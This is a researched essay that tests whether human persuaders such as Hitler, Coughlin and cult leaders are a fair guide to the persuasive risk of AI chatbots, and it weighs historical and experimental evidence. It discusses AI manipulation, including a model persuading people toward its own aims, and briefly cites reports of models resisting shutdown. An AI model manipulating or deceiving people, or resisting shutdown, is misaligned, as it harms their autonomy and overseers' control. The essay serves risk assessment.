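# Does an AI persuader need a body, a crowd or a human identity? Evidence on presence, ritual, coercion and known machine identity

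## Why human persuaders are compared with AI

AI persuasion is the use of AI systems, mostly chatbots, to change what people believe or do through conversation. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which offers people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which bypasses their judgement by deceiving them. Safety researchers are interested in both because a system with no body and no tools could still do damage through the people it talks to.

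Fluent chatbots are only a few years old, so there is little record from which to estimate how much damage they could do through persuasion. One alternative is to study human persuaders. Some preachers, agitators and leaders of closed movements began with no weapons, money or office and led others into great harm by talk. People disagree about whether such leaders are a fair guide to what a chatbot could do, because the leaders could also meet their followers, gather them in groups and threaten them, and they had the standing of fellow humans.

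### Safety cases and inability arguments

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. The nuclear industry used safety cases before AI developers took up the idea. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sorted the arguments that a developer could put into one for advanced AI into four types:

- inability: the system cannot cause a catastrophe at all
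- control: measures around the system are strong enough to prevent one
- trustworthiness: the system could cause one but will not
- deference: credible AI advisers judge that the system is safe.

An inability argument, which claims that a model cannot do something, has the advantage of holding whatever the model's aims are. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicts that early safety cases will rely on such arguments, for example that a system is safe because it crosses none of a set of capability thresholds. It also predicts that if capabilities keep growing, systems will eventually cross the thresholds, and developers will then have to show that dangerous capabilities will not lead to unacceptable harm. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) already provides a template for safety cases about cyber attacks, built around an inability argument.

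The remark that a chatbot "can only talk" is an informal inability argument. Written out, it has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The system affects the world only through the words it sends to people.
2. Words alone cannot bring about grave harm.
3. Therefore the system cannot bring about grave harm.

Engineers can check the first premise by looking at what the system has access to. It is false for any model that runs code or operates other software. The second premise is about people, and inspecting the model can't settle it, because its listeners have the hands, vehicles and bank accounts it lacks. This premise is also hard to test directly. A developer can test whether a model can break into a practice computer network, but no ethics board would let a researcher test whether a chatbot can talk volunteers into organised violence. The evidence has to come from human history and from experiments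 on milder outcomes.

### Human persuaders as a reference class

A reference class is a set of past cases used to estimate what a new case could do. For example, an insurer estimates an unfamiliar driver's risk from drivers of the same age. The estimate depends heavily on which past cases are included, and several kinds could be used for persuasive AI.

Professional campaigners are the mildest human comparison for AI. Simon cites a preprint in which chatbots did better than experienced campaigners at persuading people to give money. *Risks from AI persuasion* explains why friends and partners may be a better comparison. It gives an evolutionary argument that people should be hard to talk into important changes of action through short contact with someone they have no reason to trust. Friends and partners probably have much more influence, though good data are scarce, and this kind of persuasion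 is limited by the hours of personal attention it takes. An AI system can supply those hours, so it could have a very large effect without superhuman skill, provided that people spend a lot of time with it.

Cult leaders and demagogues are the extreme cases in this line of reasoning. They had their followers' time and trust, and they used both to do harm. One well-documented case is enough to refute the premise that words alone cannot cause grave harm, provided that words were what caused the harm in that case.

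These leaders are much less useful for estimating how likely such harm is. We know about them because they succeeded. An unknown number of would-be prophets tried just as hard to persuade people and attracted no followers, so an estimate based only on the successes will be too high.

Differences between past human persuaders and AI can make an estimate of AI's influence too low as well as too high. A human leader can give personal attention to only a few people at a time, while a chatbot can hold a great many private conversations at once, and cheaply. Simon quotes an estimate that persuasion by language model costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaign methods.

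### Five proposed disanalogies

Those who think the comparison overstates the danger can point to five features of the human cases.

- Face-to-face charisma. Followers met the leader, heard the voice and felt singled out by the attention. On this view the influence depended on physical presence, which means being in the same place, and text on a screen cannot carry it.
- Group ritual. Followers sang, marched, prayed or confessed together, and each saw the others commit themselves, sometimes through costly displays that a non-believer would avoid.
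- Physical coercion. Some leaders had guards, locked gates or beatings at their disposal. Part of what looks like persuasion in those cases may have been fear.
- Human credibility. Listeners took the leader for a fellow human, with a life and a reputation at stake.
- Known machine identity. A person who knows that a program is producing the words may discount them. The effect could also run the other way, if the person believes that a machine has no vanity and nothing to gain. Either effect requires that the person does know, which depends partly on disclosure law.

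Human credibility and known machine identity are easy to confuse. A machine can have human credibility only by passing as a person. Known machine identity concerns how the label "AI" affects a listener. A chatbot that nobody mistakes for a human could lose the sympathy people feel for a fellow human but still gain the authority of an impartial expert.

In communication research, source credibility is how expert and how trustworthy an audience judges a speaker to be, whatever the speaker is really like. The two judgements can differ. For example, a user may think a chatbot is better informed than any neighbour and still wonder whose interests it serves.

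Social presence is the feeling that one is dealing with someone who is there and responding. It comes in degrees, and a telephone call usually gives more of it than a letter. It does not require physical presence or embodiment (having a body or a visible stand-in for one). A robot in the room has both, an animated face on a screen has only embodiment, and a text chatbot has neither. Yet someone who has written to a chatbot every night for months may feel strongly that somebody is there. If charisma works mainly through social presence, a chatbot's physical absence matters less than it first appears to.

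### The three-part test

Pointing out that an AI system lacks something the human leaders had does not by itself lower the estimate. The missing feature lowers it only if all of the following hold:

(a) the feature was necessary to the human cases, or added much to them (contribution)

(b) the AI system lacks it (absence)

(c) nothing else does the same work (replacement).

If any one of these conditions fails, the feature gives no reason to revise the estimate.

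Let H be the rate at which human persuaders produced some result, s the share of that result that depended on the feature, and r the share of the loss that a replacement makes up for. For a system that lacks the feature entirely, the adjusted estimate is H × (1 − s × (1 − r)). If the feature was strictly necessary, s = 1, and the estimate falls to zero when nothing replaces it. If the feature only helped, s is less than 1 and the estimate falls by only part of H.

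Each condition needs a different kind of evidence. For contribution, a single case in which the harm occurred without the feature shows that the feature was not strictly necessary. The feature may still have mattered, and testing that requires comparing places or groups that had more or less of it, or running experiments that vary it deliberately. Absence depends on the product and changes as developers add voices, faces and robot bodies. Replacement is the hardest condition to meet for anyone making an inability argument, because they have to show that no substitute exists. Possible substitutes include long private conversations and human intermediaries who do in the physical world what a remote persuader cannot.

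The formula treats each feature separately, but the features may not be independent. A speaker may seem charismatic largely because a crowd is cheering, so subtracting for both the missing charisma and the missing crowd may count the same loss twice.

### Example – an invented commune

This case is invented, and so are its numbers.

A preacher who runs a farming commune asks his followers to hand over their savings. Of 100 followers who attend his evening singing, 20 do so. Of another 100 who live far away and receive only his letters, 10 do. If a chatbot sends the same appeals to 100 users, each alone at home, how many should one expect to hand over their savings?

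The gatherings appear to contribute half of the result, so s = 0.5. Ten people paid without them, so they were not necessary. The figure may be too high if the followers who chose to live near the preacher were keener from the start. The chatbot holds no gatherings, so the absence condition is met. For replacement, suppose that users find one another in an online group, announce their payments and congratulate each other there, and that this restores half of what was lost. Then r = 0.5, and the estimate is 20 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.5), or 15 users in 100.

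The estimate fell from 20 to 15 because the ritual was missing. It would have fallen to 10 if there had been no online group. If the letter-readers had paid as often as the singers, the evidence would not have shown that ritual contributes, and the estimate would have stayed at 20.

### Four outcomes that studies measure

"Persuasion" can refer to quite different results, and it matters which of them a study measured.

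A changed opinion is the easiest effect of persuasion to measure. Researchers ask people to place their view on a scale, usually from 0 to 100, before and after a message or conversation. Simon describes a study by the UK's AI Security Institute and others in which more than 42,000 participants discussed political issues with 19 language models. Their views moved about 10 points on average relative to a control group, a shift that can leave a person on the same side of the question.

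A single act of commitment, such as a donation or a signature, is better evidence of influence than a rating on a scale, but it does not always follow from a changed opinion. People also give money to end an awkward conversation.

Lasting commitment means the person keeps going for months, despite sacrifices and the objections of friends and relatives. A study that ends on the day of the conversation cannot detect such commitment.

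Organised harm requires several people to act together to injure others or themselves. Somebody has to plan, hand out tasks and keep those who waver from leaving. Some participants may go along out of loyalty or fear without ever having changed their opinion.

No formula converts ten points on an attitude scale into a probability of organised harm. Simon doubts that the strong experimental results will carry over to the world at full strength, because researchers pay participants for their attention, while a persuader outside the laboratory must first win it. Google DeepMind (2026) tests attitudes and actions separately. Its researchers record each participant's attitude, then randomly assign the participant to a comparison condition without AI, a model with no explicit instruction to steer, or a model with one. Afterwards, the researchers measure the attitude again and give the participant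 an opportunity to act. The notorious human leaders are included in the comparison because of lasting commitment and organised harm. These outcomes differ from the ones such a test measures, so any argument that joins the two kinds of evidence has to account for the steps between them.

### Persuasion in developers' safety frameworks

The largest AI developers publish frameworks that describe which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. OpenAI and Google changed their approaches to persuasion in opposite directions in 2025.

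The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four risk categories, alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. It graded each from "low" to "critical". The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), has three tracked categories, and persuasion is not among them. It is also not named among the new research categories, which are for possible severe risks that do not yet meet OpenAI's criteria for tracking. OpenAI said it would instead handle persuasion risks through its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, through limits on the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and through investigations of misuse.

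These measures govern how models behave and how customers use them. None depends on showing that a model is a weak persuader, so in Clymer and colleagues' terms they are closer to control and trustworthiness than to inability. Fortune (2025) reported that the revised framework as a whole divided safety specialists, some of whom praised its clearer risk categories. The blogger thezvi objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI was downgrading and excluding key risk areas.

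In May 2026, OpenAI added a separate Frontier Governance Framework to these documents (OpenAI, 2026). It explains how the company's practices align with Californian and European rules, and it keeps the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. In August, OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, so the list of tracked categories may change again. An October revision of the Model Spec makes honesty and human agency two of its five core values, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. OpenAI conceded that its models do not yet fully reflect the new text.

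Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September as a new "critical capability level", the company's term for a threshold above which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without safeguards. A representative told Axios that the company had developed new evaluations for harmful manipulation, including some with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025).

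The current wording is in version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April. A model reaches the threshold if its exchanges with people can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in particular high-stakes settings, and if this could reasonably result in additional harm on a severe scale. Google measures the additional harm against a world without generative AI. It calls the threshold exploratory and the research behind it nascent. Version 3.1 also raised the recommended protection against theft of such a model, as Rijo noted in September in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (2026). Google advises against very costly security here because it thinks harm from manipulation would develop relatively slowly and society has its own defences.

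Google in effect makes an inability argument for models below all of its thresholds. It deems their risk acceptable because they should lack the capabilities needed to contribute substantially to the harm. Once a model reaches a threshold, Google requires a safety case before releasing it widely. Google wrote the manipulation threshold for misuse, where a person uses a manipulative model on others. A model that persuaded people in pursuit of its own aims would need the same ability, so a sound finding of inability would cover that case too.

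Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) applies the framework to the company's newest model and includes a full assessment of harmful manipulation, with independent external testing. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi quotes Google's summary of the thresholds it cannot rule out the model approaching without mitigations. The summary lists cyber attacks, biological information, and stealth and situational awareness, but does not mention manipulation.

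## Historical data on speeches, marches and radio

Weimar Germany, the republic that Hitler's dictatorship replaced in 1933, offers unusually good data for comparing places where a persuader was more or less present. It held frequent elections with detailed local results, and records survive of where Hitler spoke, where his followers marched and where radio transmitters stood. Similar data exist for the United States in the 1930s, when a Catholic priest reached millions by radio.

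Most of these studies measure votes. A vote is private and takes little effort, so it is closer to a changed opinion than to lasting commitment or organised harm.

### How difference-in-differences works

Campaigners choose where a speaker appears. If a party does well in the towns its leader visited, the visits may have won votes, or the party may have picked towns where it was already popular. A simple comparison of visited and unvisited towns can't separate these explanations.

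Difference-in-differences compares changes instead of levels. Researchers take the change in the vote between two elections in places the speaker visited and subtract the change over the same period in places the speaker did not. Fixed characteristics of a place, such as its religion, cancel out as long as their influence on the vote stays the same. National events also cancel out if they shift the vote equally everywhere. The figures below are invented.

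| | First election | Second election | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visited county | 20% | 34% | +14 points |
| Unvisited county | 15% | 28% | +13 points |

The visited county ends up six points ahead, but the estimated effect of the visit is 14 − 13, or one point. This estimate is correct only if the two counties would have changed by the same amount without the visit. Nobody can observe that directly, so researchers check whether visited and unvisited places followed similar trends before the visit, and they look for comparison places that closely resemble the visited ones.

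### Hitler's speeches, 1927–1933

In March 1925 Bavaria banned Hitler from speaking in public, and many other German states followed. Bavaria lifted its ban two years later. From then until the election of March 1933, he made 455 public appearances, with an estimated total attendance of at least 4.5 million. His party, the NSDAP, won less than 3% of the vote in 1928 and more than 37% in July 1932.

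Selb and Munzert (2018), in *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects*, asked how much Hitler's speeches contributed to this rise. They chose Hitler because campaign speeches should have worked for him if they work for anyone. He campaigned far more than his rivals, used aircraft and loudspeakers, and had a reputation as an exceptional orator.

The political scientists Selb and Munzert compared election results in 1,000 counties and, for 1928 to 1930, in 3,864 municipalities. They counted a place as exposed if its centre lay within ten kilometres of one of Hitler's appearances. Hitler's staff chose the venues, so the researchers first modelled where he was likely to speak. He favoured populous places and, once he began to fly, places near an airfield. The researchers then paired each exposed county with an unexposed one that had almost the same predicted chance of a visit.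 They excluded a further ten-kilometre ring around the exposed areas, in case the effects had spread there.

Most of their estimates for the Nazi vote, the Communist vote and turnout were within one percentage point of zero, as a share of all eligible voters. Hardly any differed significantly from zero. Between 1930 and July 1932, when the Nazi party made its largest gains, the estimated effect of a visit on its vote was negative. Neither the number of visits nor the size of the crowd, which ranged from 400 to about 100,000, made a systematic difference.

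The largest estimated effect was on turnout in 1930, which was 2.4 percentage points lower in exposed areas, apparently at the Communists' expense. Selb and Munzert link this drop to the violence Nazis used around campaign events to intimidate opponents. If they are right, the clearest effect of Hitler's early appearances came from coercion.

Hitler's appearances generally had negligible effects, except in the presidential runoff of April 1932. The incumbent, Paul von Hindenburg, had limited the campaign to six days by decree and did not campaign in person. Hitler chartered a plane and made 21 appearances across the country, up to five in a day. His vote rose more in the places he visited, though he still lost by a wide margin. The Hertie School press release *Hitler’s campaign appearances had little effect on election results* puts the gain at one to two points in the surrounding counties.

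One explanation is that the effects of a speech fade quickly, and the runoff vote took place before they had faded. Selb and Munzert tested this idea by counting only appearances in the last two, four, eight or twelve weeks before each election, but the results were inconclusive. The runoff campaign was also one-sided, which may have mattered as much as its brevity.

The counties Hitler did not visit also had Nazi campaigns, with local speakers and party branches. Selb and Munzert therefore measured what Hitler's own presence added to an existing campaign. Their near-zero result is compatible with a large effect from the party's other speakers, who were also physically present. A chatbot without human helpers would have neither the leader nor those speakers.

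### Nazi marches in Hamburg, 1932

The Nazi party held two marches through Hamburg, on 17 and 20 April 1932, beginning one week after the runoff. About 13,000 people took part. Columns set out from several points and met for a final assembly where party leaders spoke. The second march was held after dusk, with torches.

Caprettini, Caesmann and colleagues (2025), in *Going Viral*, reconstructed the march routes from police files and newspapers. Using the addresses of some 400,000 households, they calculated what share of the households assigned to each of 622 polling stations lived within 200 metres of a march. They then made a difference-in-differences comparison of the stations' results in two elections shortly before the marches and three afterwards. Between the two earlier elections, Nazi support had not grown faster along the future routes.

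After the marches, the Nazi vote rose by about one point more at a fully exposed polling station than at one with no exposure (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 1.6). The study's introduction gives the difference as almost two points. The party's average gain across the city was 5.6 points. The difference between exposed and unexposed polling stations was still there in March 1933, more than 300 days later.

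Party planners preferred wide streets, and routes across a city tend to pass through its centre, so the exposed areas may have been unusual in other ways. Caprettini and colleagues simulated 500 alternative sets of marches with similar routes and adjusted for how likely each area was to lie near a march, and the direct effect remained.

The average effect combines gains in some areas with losses in others. The marches helped the Nazis where they were already strong. Among polling stations that had given them 35–40% of the vote in April, 77% of those exposed to the marches passed 40% in July, compared with 66% of the others. Where the party was weak, the marches seem to have put voters off. Among stations at 15–20% in April, 38% of those exposed passed 20%, compared with 44% of the others. The effect changed from a gain to a loss below about 29% support. The weaker areas had many more blue-collar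 workers, and the stronger ones had more shopkeepers and telephones.

The researchers also looked for indirect effects on people who lived nowhere near a march but knew people who did. No record of friendships in 1932 exists, so they used the influenza epidemic of 1918, which had spread through personal contact. If deaths in two neighbourhoods had peaked at the same time, they treated the residents as socially connected. Neighbourhoods with strong connections to the marching routes also moved towards the Nazis, and this indirect effect grew from about a third of the total in July to around half by November.

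This part of the evidence is less secure. A map of influenza deaths is a rough guide to who talked to whom fourteen years later. The measure also includes how far the vote had shifted in the connected areas, although an unscaled version gave similar results. The abstract of the journal version (Caesmann, Caprettini and colleagues, 2025) reports the polarisation but does not mention indirect effects.

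Caprettini and colleagues tentatively suggest that the marches worked by giving middle-class voters new evidence that the party could organise something large and orderly. Turnout did not change, so the marches did not simply bring existing supporters to the polls. Bystanders were also unlikely to recognise the marchers, many of whom came from outside the city. A persuader could in principle convey the same evidence of organisation in other ways, for example on film.

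### How both results can be right

The two German studies disagree less than their main findings suggest. Counties in the study of speeches averaged about 41,000 eligible voters, while a Hamburg polling station received about 1,300 votes. If a fifth of a county's voters lived close enough to an event to be affected, and their support rose by one percentage point, support across the county would rise by 0.2 points, which a county-level analysis would probably miss.

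Polarisation makes a county average harder to interpret, because a visit that won votes in a middle-class suburb and lost them in a workers' district could leave the county's total unchanged.

Indirect effects would also push an estimate towards zero. When acquaintances carry a message into an unvisited county, the vote rises there too, and the difference between visited and unvisited counties shrinks. The ten-kilometre ring removes near neighbours from the comparison but not more distant friends or relatives, and in Hamburg social connection had little to do with physical distance.

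The events also differed in who saw them. People chose to attend speeches, and many of them may already have intended to vote for the speaker, while a march went past the homes of people who had not asked to see it.

The studies suggest that presence added only a little to the Nazi vote. Even among voters who lived along the Hamburg routes, the marches' direct effect was less than a fifth of the party's gain over the period. In the adjustment formula, s, the share of the result that depended on the feature, is therefore below 0.2 for the marches, before counting any indirect effects. For Hitler's speeches, it would usually be close to zero.

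The Hamburg marches are evidence about the effect of crowds more than the effect of a leader's charisma, and only about how crowds affect spectators. The group-ritual disanalogy mainly concerns participants, who see one another commit themselves, and nobody in Hamburg measured how marching affected them.

*Right-Wing Protest and Hate Crimes* (Sardoschau and Casanueva-Artís, 2026) examined about 10,000 German municipalities between 2015 and 2019, using the weather on the day of a planned protest as a natural experiment. Protests on pleasant days drew larger crowds and more media attention, and the probability of hate crimes afterwards rose by 8.6 percentage points. Most of the offenders were known extremists with earlier offences who acted alone. The protests appear to have prompted people who were already dangerous, but the study can't separate the effect of the crowd in the street from that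 of the media coverage, which people could follow at home.

### German radio under two governments

Radio carries a speaker's voice without their physical presence. German radio is especially informative because its political content reversed between the elections of November 1932 and March 1933, while signal availability changed only slightly. The stations carried almost no politics before 1929. From 1929 they favoured the Weimar government and gave the Nazis almost no access. Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933 and gained control of the stations. He had never spoken on the radio before, but he spoke on it 16 times in the five weeks before the March election.

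In *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015) calculated radio signal strength in over 900 districts from the transmitters' position and power and the terrain. They compared changes in the Nazi vote between districts with better and worse reception. In 1928, when radio was still apolitical, signal strength had no significant relationship with the Nazi vote. This makes it less likely that areas with good reception already had different politics.

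In 1930, when radio broadcasts favoured the government, the Nazi party gained less ground where reception was good. Adena and colleagues estimate that without radio it would have won 22.3% of the national vote instead of 18.2%. In March 1933 the party gained more where reception was good. Radio accounted for an estimated 2.9 points of its 43.9% vote share, or about a quarter of its gain since the previous November.

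Adena and colleagues also calculated persuasion rates, meaning the share of an audience who changed their behaviour because of what they heard. The rate was 36.8% for the 1930 message not to vote for extremist parties and 9.8% for the 1933 message to vote for the Nazis, assuming four listeners with a vote for every radio subscription. The researchers caution against comparing the figures directly, because it is easier to talk people out of voting for a party than into it. The Nazi campaign of 1933 was also shorter and aimed mainly at poor workers, who seldom owned a radio. Even so, mainstream politicians speaking from a studio had the larger effect, though none of them had Hitler's reputation as an orator.

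After the Nazi takeover, radio was also associated with joining the party, a step well beyond voting. More people joined where reception was better, although radio had no significant relationship with party membership in 1932. The researchers calculate that radio persuaded 58% of those who joined in the first months of 1933, but some of these people may simply have seen an advantage in belonging to the governing party.

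The study links radio to the persecution of Jews in the later 1930s. A one-standard-deviation increase in signal strength was associated with 21% more deportations up to 1942, many of which began with denunciations by ordinary Germans. Adena and colleagues considered whether the broadcasts changed people's views or merely showed those who already hated Jews that they could act without punishment. In towns with a Jewish community but no pogroms in the fourteenth century, the broadcasts reduced deportations and antisemitic letters to a Nazi newspaper. A signal that hatred would go unpunished could not have had that effect, so at least some of the influence must have come from the broadcasts persuading listeners or failing to persuade them.

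This is the radio evidence that comes closest to organised harm. The speakers were absent, but the harm depended on human intermediaries, because neighbours made the denunciations and a police state acted on them.

The figures for March 1933 need similar care because by then the Nazis controlled the police, had arrested Communist leaders and were attacking Social Democratic meetings. Comparing districts accounts for intimidation that affected them all equally, but not for the authority Hitler had as chancellor. Voters may have listened to him differently a year earlier, before he held that office.

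### Father Coughlin's broadcasts

Charles Coughlin, a Catholic priest without government backing, began broadcasting radio programmes for children in the 1920s. He turned to politics during the Great Depression and reached about 30 million listeners a week. He bought airtime for a national network and combined attacks on bankers and Communists with antisemitism and sympathy for fascism.

*Media, pulpit, and populist persuasion* (Wang, 2021) estimated how radio broadcasts by Father Charles Coughlin, who opposed Franklin D. Roosevelt, affected the 1936 presidential election. It compared otherwise similar counties that happened to receive stronger or weaker signals. A signal one standard deviation stronger reduced Roosevelt's vote share by 2.4 percentage points, or about 4% of his average share.

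Coughlin first supported Roosevelt and later opposed him. In his 1933 broadcasts, about 66% of his references to Roosevelt were favourable and none were hostile. In 1936, almost 80% were hostile and none were favourable. He therefore built much of his following while supporting Roosevelt, which makes it less likely that he merely attracted people who already disliked the president.

The stronger signal raised the share of people who listened regularly by 12.1 points and lowered Roosevelt's vote share by 2.4 points, so he lost about 20 votes for every 100 additional listeners. Without the broadcasts, Roosevelt would have received an estimated 70.7% of the vote, so only about 71 of those 100 listeners would otherwise have voted for him. Dividing 20 by 71 gives a persuasion rate of about 28%. In *Demagoguery on the airwaves* (2021), an American Economic Association interview, Wang put the usual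 range for news media at 6–20%.

The 28% estimate has a standard error of about 9 points, so its 95% interval runs from roughly 11% to 46%. The listening figures come from an April 1938 poll that asked people whether they had listened before the 1936 election, and some will have misremembered.

Wang also found effects that persisted after Coughlin left the air, which suggests that his influence went beyond one election. Places with more exposure to his broadcasts bought fewer war bonds during the Second World War and were more likely to form a branch of the German-American Bund, a pro-Nazi organisation. The effect on the Bund appeared only after his broadcasts had become more antisemitic in the late 1930s, so it is better explained by what he said than by a lasting difference between the places. Forming a branch is better evidence of commitment than a vote, because people in each town had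 to hold meetings and sustain the effort themselves.

### What the radio speakers still had

Radio changed votes on a large scale without the speaker being physically present. Its effects were at least comparable to those of marches and visits, though the studies use different units, so the effects can't be ranked exactly. This weakens the argument that face-to-face charisma gives humans an advantage in shaping mass opinion, but humans still have several other advantages.

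Coughlin's audience knew who he was. Wang told the interviewer that people trusted Coughlin partly because he was a religious authority, and the effect on the vote was larger among Catholics. His voice also seems to have created strong social presence. The novelist Wallace Stegner, quoted in the interview, described a warm and confidential tone that brought listeners back to the station. A text chatbot has neither the priest's standing nor his voice. A voice product can supply something like the voice, but radio studies can't show how listeners respond when they know that the voice belongs to a machine.

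Radio listeners were not necessarily alone. Germans often listened in groups in the 1920s and early 1930s, and the Nazis later organised group listening through local party branches. Coughlin published a weekly newspaper, and his Catholic listeners had parishes. Radio removed the speaker's physical presence, but not the organisation or the company of other listeners. It is therefore weak evidence about a persuader who reaches each person separately and has no local followers. Door-to-door canvassing, which experimenters can vary deliberately, gives some indication of what private contact adds.

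Election results also reveal very little about an inner circle. If a speech turned 100 people in an average German county into lifelong militants, they would make up about 0.24% of its eligible voters, too few to stand out in the county's total. Selb and Munzert say that Hitler's appearances may have helped with fund-raising and recruiting members, but the surviving samples of party records were too small for them to detect local recruitment just after a speech.

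Individual recollections suggest effects that vote totals may miss. Caprettini and colleagues cite a young woman who watched a torchlit Nazi march and felt an overwhelming desire to belong to the people in it. One such memory can't show how common the reaction was, or whether she would have joined anyway. But a movement that intends violence needs a few people like her more than it needs another percentage point of the vote. This kind of conversion is easier to study in closed movements, where former members have described how they joined and why they stayed.

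## Case studies of ritual, isolation and coercion in closed movements

Members of closed movements often give up jobs, property and family ties, which voters and radio listeners rarely do. Three such movements ended in deaths, and they relied on presence, ritual and force to different degrees.

More than 900 Americans died on 18 November 1978 at Jonestown, the jungle settlement that Jim Jones's church, Peoples Temple, had built in Guyana. *Peoples Temple* (Moore, 2006) describes the deaths as a mass murder-suicide. In 1995 members of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese movement led by Shoko Asahara, attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas. In 1997 all 39 active members of Heaven's Gate, including its leader, Marshall Applewhite, took their own lives. The American group had expected a spacecraft to take it to a higher world.

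Wessinger (2000), in *How the Millennium Comes Violently*, studied all three as millennial movements, which expect a radical transformation of the world. The book attributes violence to a group's internal life combined with how outsiders respond to it. On that view, a leader's talk is at most part of the explanation.

The table divides each case into four stages. Recruitment runs from first contact to joining. Commitment is when members give up money, relatives or privacy. Prevention of exit covers whatever kept doubters from leaving, and it overlaps with commitment. Isolation here means little contact with outsiders who might object, and it can occur without force.

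| Stage | Peoples Temple | Aum Shinrikyo | Heaven's Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Presence and group worship, with some first contact by television | Presence, in yoga classes | Presence, at public meetings |
| Commitment | Communal life, with more isolation after each move | Communes, ascetic training and isolation | Strict group routine from 1976, isolation from families, leaders often absent at first |
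| Prevention of exit | Threats linked to defections from 1973, later a remote site | Force by 1989 | Little or no force; members left until the final weeks |
| Harmful act | Group assembly with the leader present and some force | Small team without the leader present | Group ritual with the leader present and no known force |

### When each feature entered

None of the three leaders needed force to attract followers. Smith (2021), a history thesis on Peoples Temple, describes how Hyacinth Thrash, a black woman living in Indiana, joined the church in 1957. Her sister had seen Jones and his racially integrated choir on television and shouted that she had found her church. As with Coughlin's listeners, the first contact came through a broadcast, but this one showed a group as well as a speaker.

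Applewhite and his co-leader, Bonnie Nettles, found their early followers at public meetings. Lalich (2004) reports in *Using the Bounded Choice Model as an Analytical Tool* that they gained more than 100 followers from the first four meetings. Most of these recruits described themselves as seekers and had already tried other spiritual paths. Many also had no settled plans, for example because they were about to finish college or had just ended a relationship.

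Peoples Temple and Heaven's Gate both went through periods without their leaders. Jim Jones spent part of the early 1960s away from Indianapolis, and his congregation continued but faltered, according to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Peoples Temple Timeline*. After his return in 1965 he persuaded about 140 people to move to California. The leaders of Heaven's Gate kept away from their followers for long periods, saying that other people's company lowered their "vibrational level". Most members usually did not know where the leaders were. Some drifted away, but Lalich argues that those who stayed became more dependent on the leaders.

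These episodes suggest that a movement loses some members when its leader is absent, but its influence over the rest doesn't necessarily weaken. They don't show the effect of physical presence alone, because Jones's congregation also lost his day-to-day management.

Heaven's Gate imposed strict group discipline on followers it had already recruited. In April 1976, a year after their first successful meeting, the leaders gathered their followers at a campground in Wyoming and began to regulate daily life. Members reported to a central post every twelve minutes, went for long periods without speaking and held meetings to criticise one another's lapses. The first effect of the new regime was to drive away the less committed, and the group quickly shrank by half or more.

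In Peoples Temple, isolation increased in steps. The church moved from Indiana to California in 1965, and many members moved on to Guyana in 1977. Each move took them further from relatives and former neighbours.

Aum Shinrikyo began in 1984 as a small yoga group in Tokyo and later set up communes, where full-time members cut their family ties and practised severe austerities. Japanese courts found that in 1989, six years before the group's attack on the Tokyo subway, its founder, Shoko Asahara, ordered the killing of a follower who wanted to leave. Other followers carried out both the killing and the subway attack, and Asahara was not on the trains.

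### Personal bonds and the decision to join

The sociologists Lofland and Stark (1965), in *Becoming a World-Saver*, observed recruitment to a closed movement while it was happening. They studied a small religious group on the American West Coast whose members expected God to restore the world by 1967. They disguised the group's identity, but Breschel identifies it in the *Encyclopedia of Religion and Society* as the early American branch of the Unification Church. The researchers attended its activities from early 1962 to mid-1963 and interviewed converts, their families and workmates, and people who had shown some interest but had not joined.

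Lofland and Stark concluded that conversion required seven conditions:

1. The person feels acute and lasting tension between life as it is and as it should be.
2. He or she looks to religion to resolve it.
3. Conventional religion has failed to do so, and the person has become a seeker.
4. The person meets the group at a turning point, such as a move or the end of a course of study.
5. He or she forms an emotional bond with at least one member.
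6. Ties to people outside are weak or do not get in the way.
7. The person has intensive contact with committed members.

People who met only the first six conditions became what Lofland and Stark call verbal converts. They sincerely professed the belief but did little for the group, so their conversion resembles a changed opinion. Only those who also met the seventh condition became total converts, who put their lives at the group's disposal and so showed something like lasting commitment.

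Personal bonds usually came before belief. One graduate student had turned his life over to the group's missionary for some weeks while still trying to reconcile her teaching with his intellect. Lofland and Stark write that "final conversion was coming to accept the opinions of one's friends." Bonds outside the group could prevent conversion. A newly married student left because his wife was unhappy there, although he still thought the message was probably true and stopped believing it only months later.

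The missionary's first five American converts illustrate the seventh condition. They professed the belief many months before they acted on it, and became total converts only after she moved into the house of two of them, within a few dozen yards of two others. Members later worked hard to persuade sympathisers to move into the group's shared homes.

This is evidence that the physical presence of the missionary and other members contributed to lasting commitment. The founder was still based in Korea, so his face-to-face charisma can't explain these conversions.

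Lofland and Stark define intensive contact as daily or even hourly access to committed members, which they say implies physical proximity, as it largely did in 1962. A chatbot can offer hourly access without proximity, and the study cannot separate their effects. A chatbot might replace much of what the shared homes provided if conversion depended on having somebody available to interpret each day's events, but it would replace much less if conversion depended on eating, working and praying with other people.

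The group had only 21 converts by mid-1963, and the researchers had full information on 15 of them. They derived the seven conditions from the same people whose conversions they were explaining. In *The Lofland-Stark Conversion Model* (1980), Snow and Phillips studied an American Buddhist movement and found little support for the model as a whole, although emotional bonds and intensive interaction did appear essential. Greil and Rudy compared ten case studies in *What Have We Learned From Process Models Of Conversion* (1984) and singled out the same two conditions. According to Breschel, Lofland later said that he had not meant the model to be applied more widely.

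### How few visitors joined

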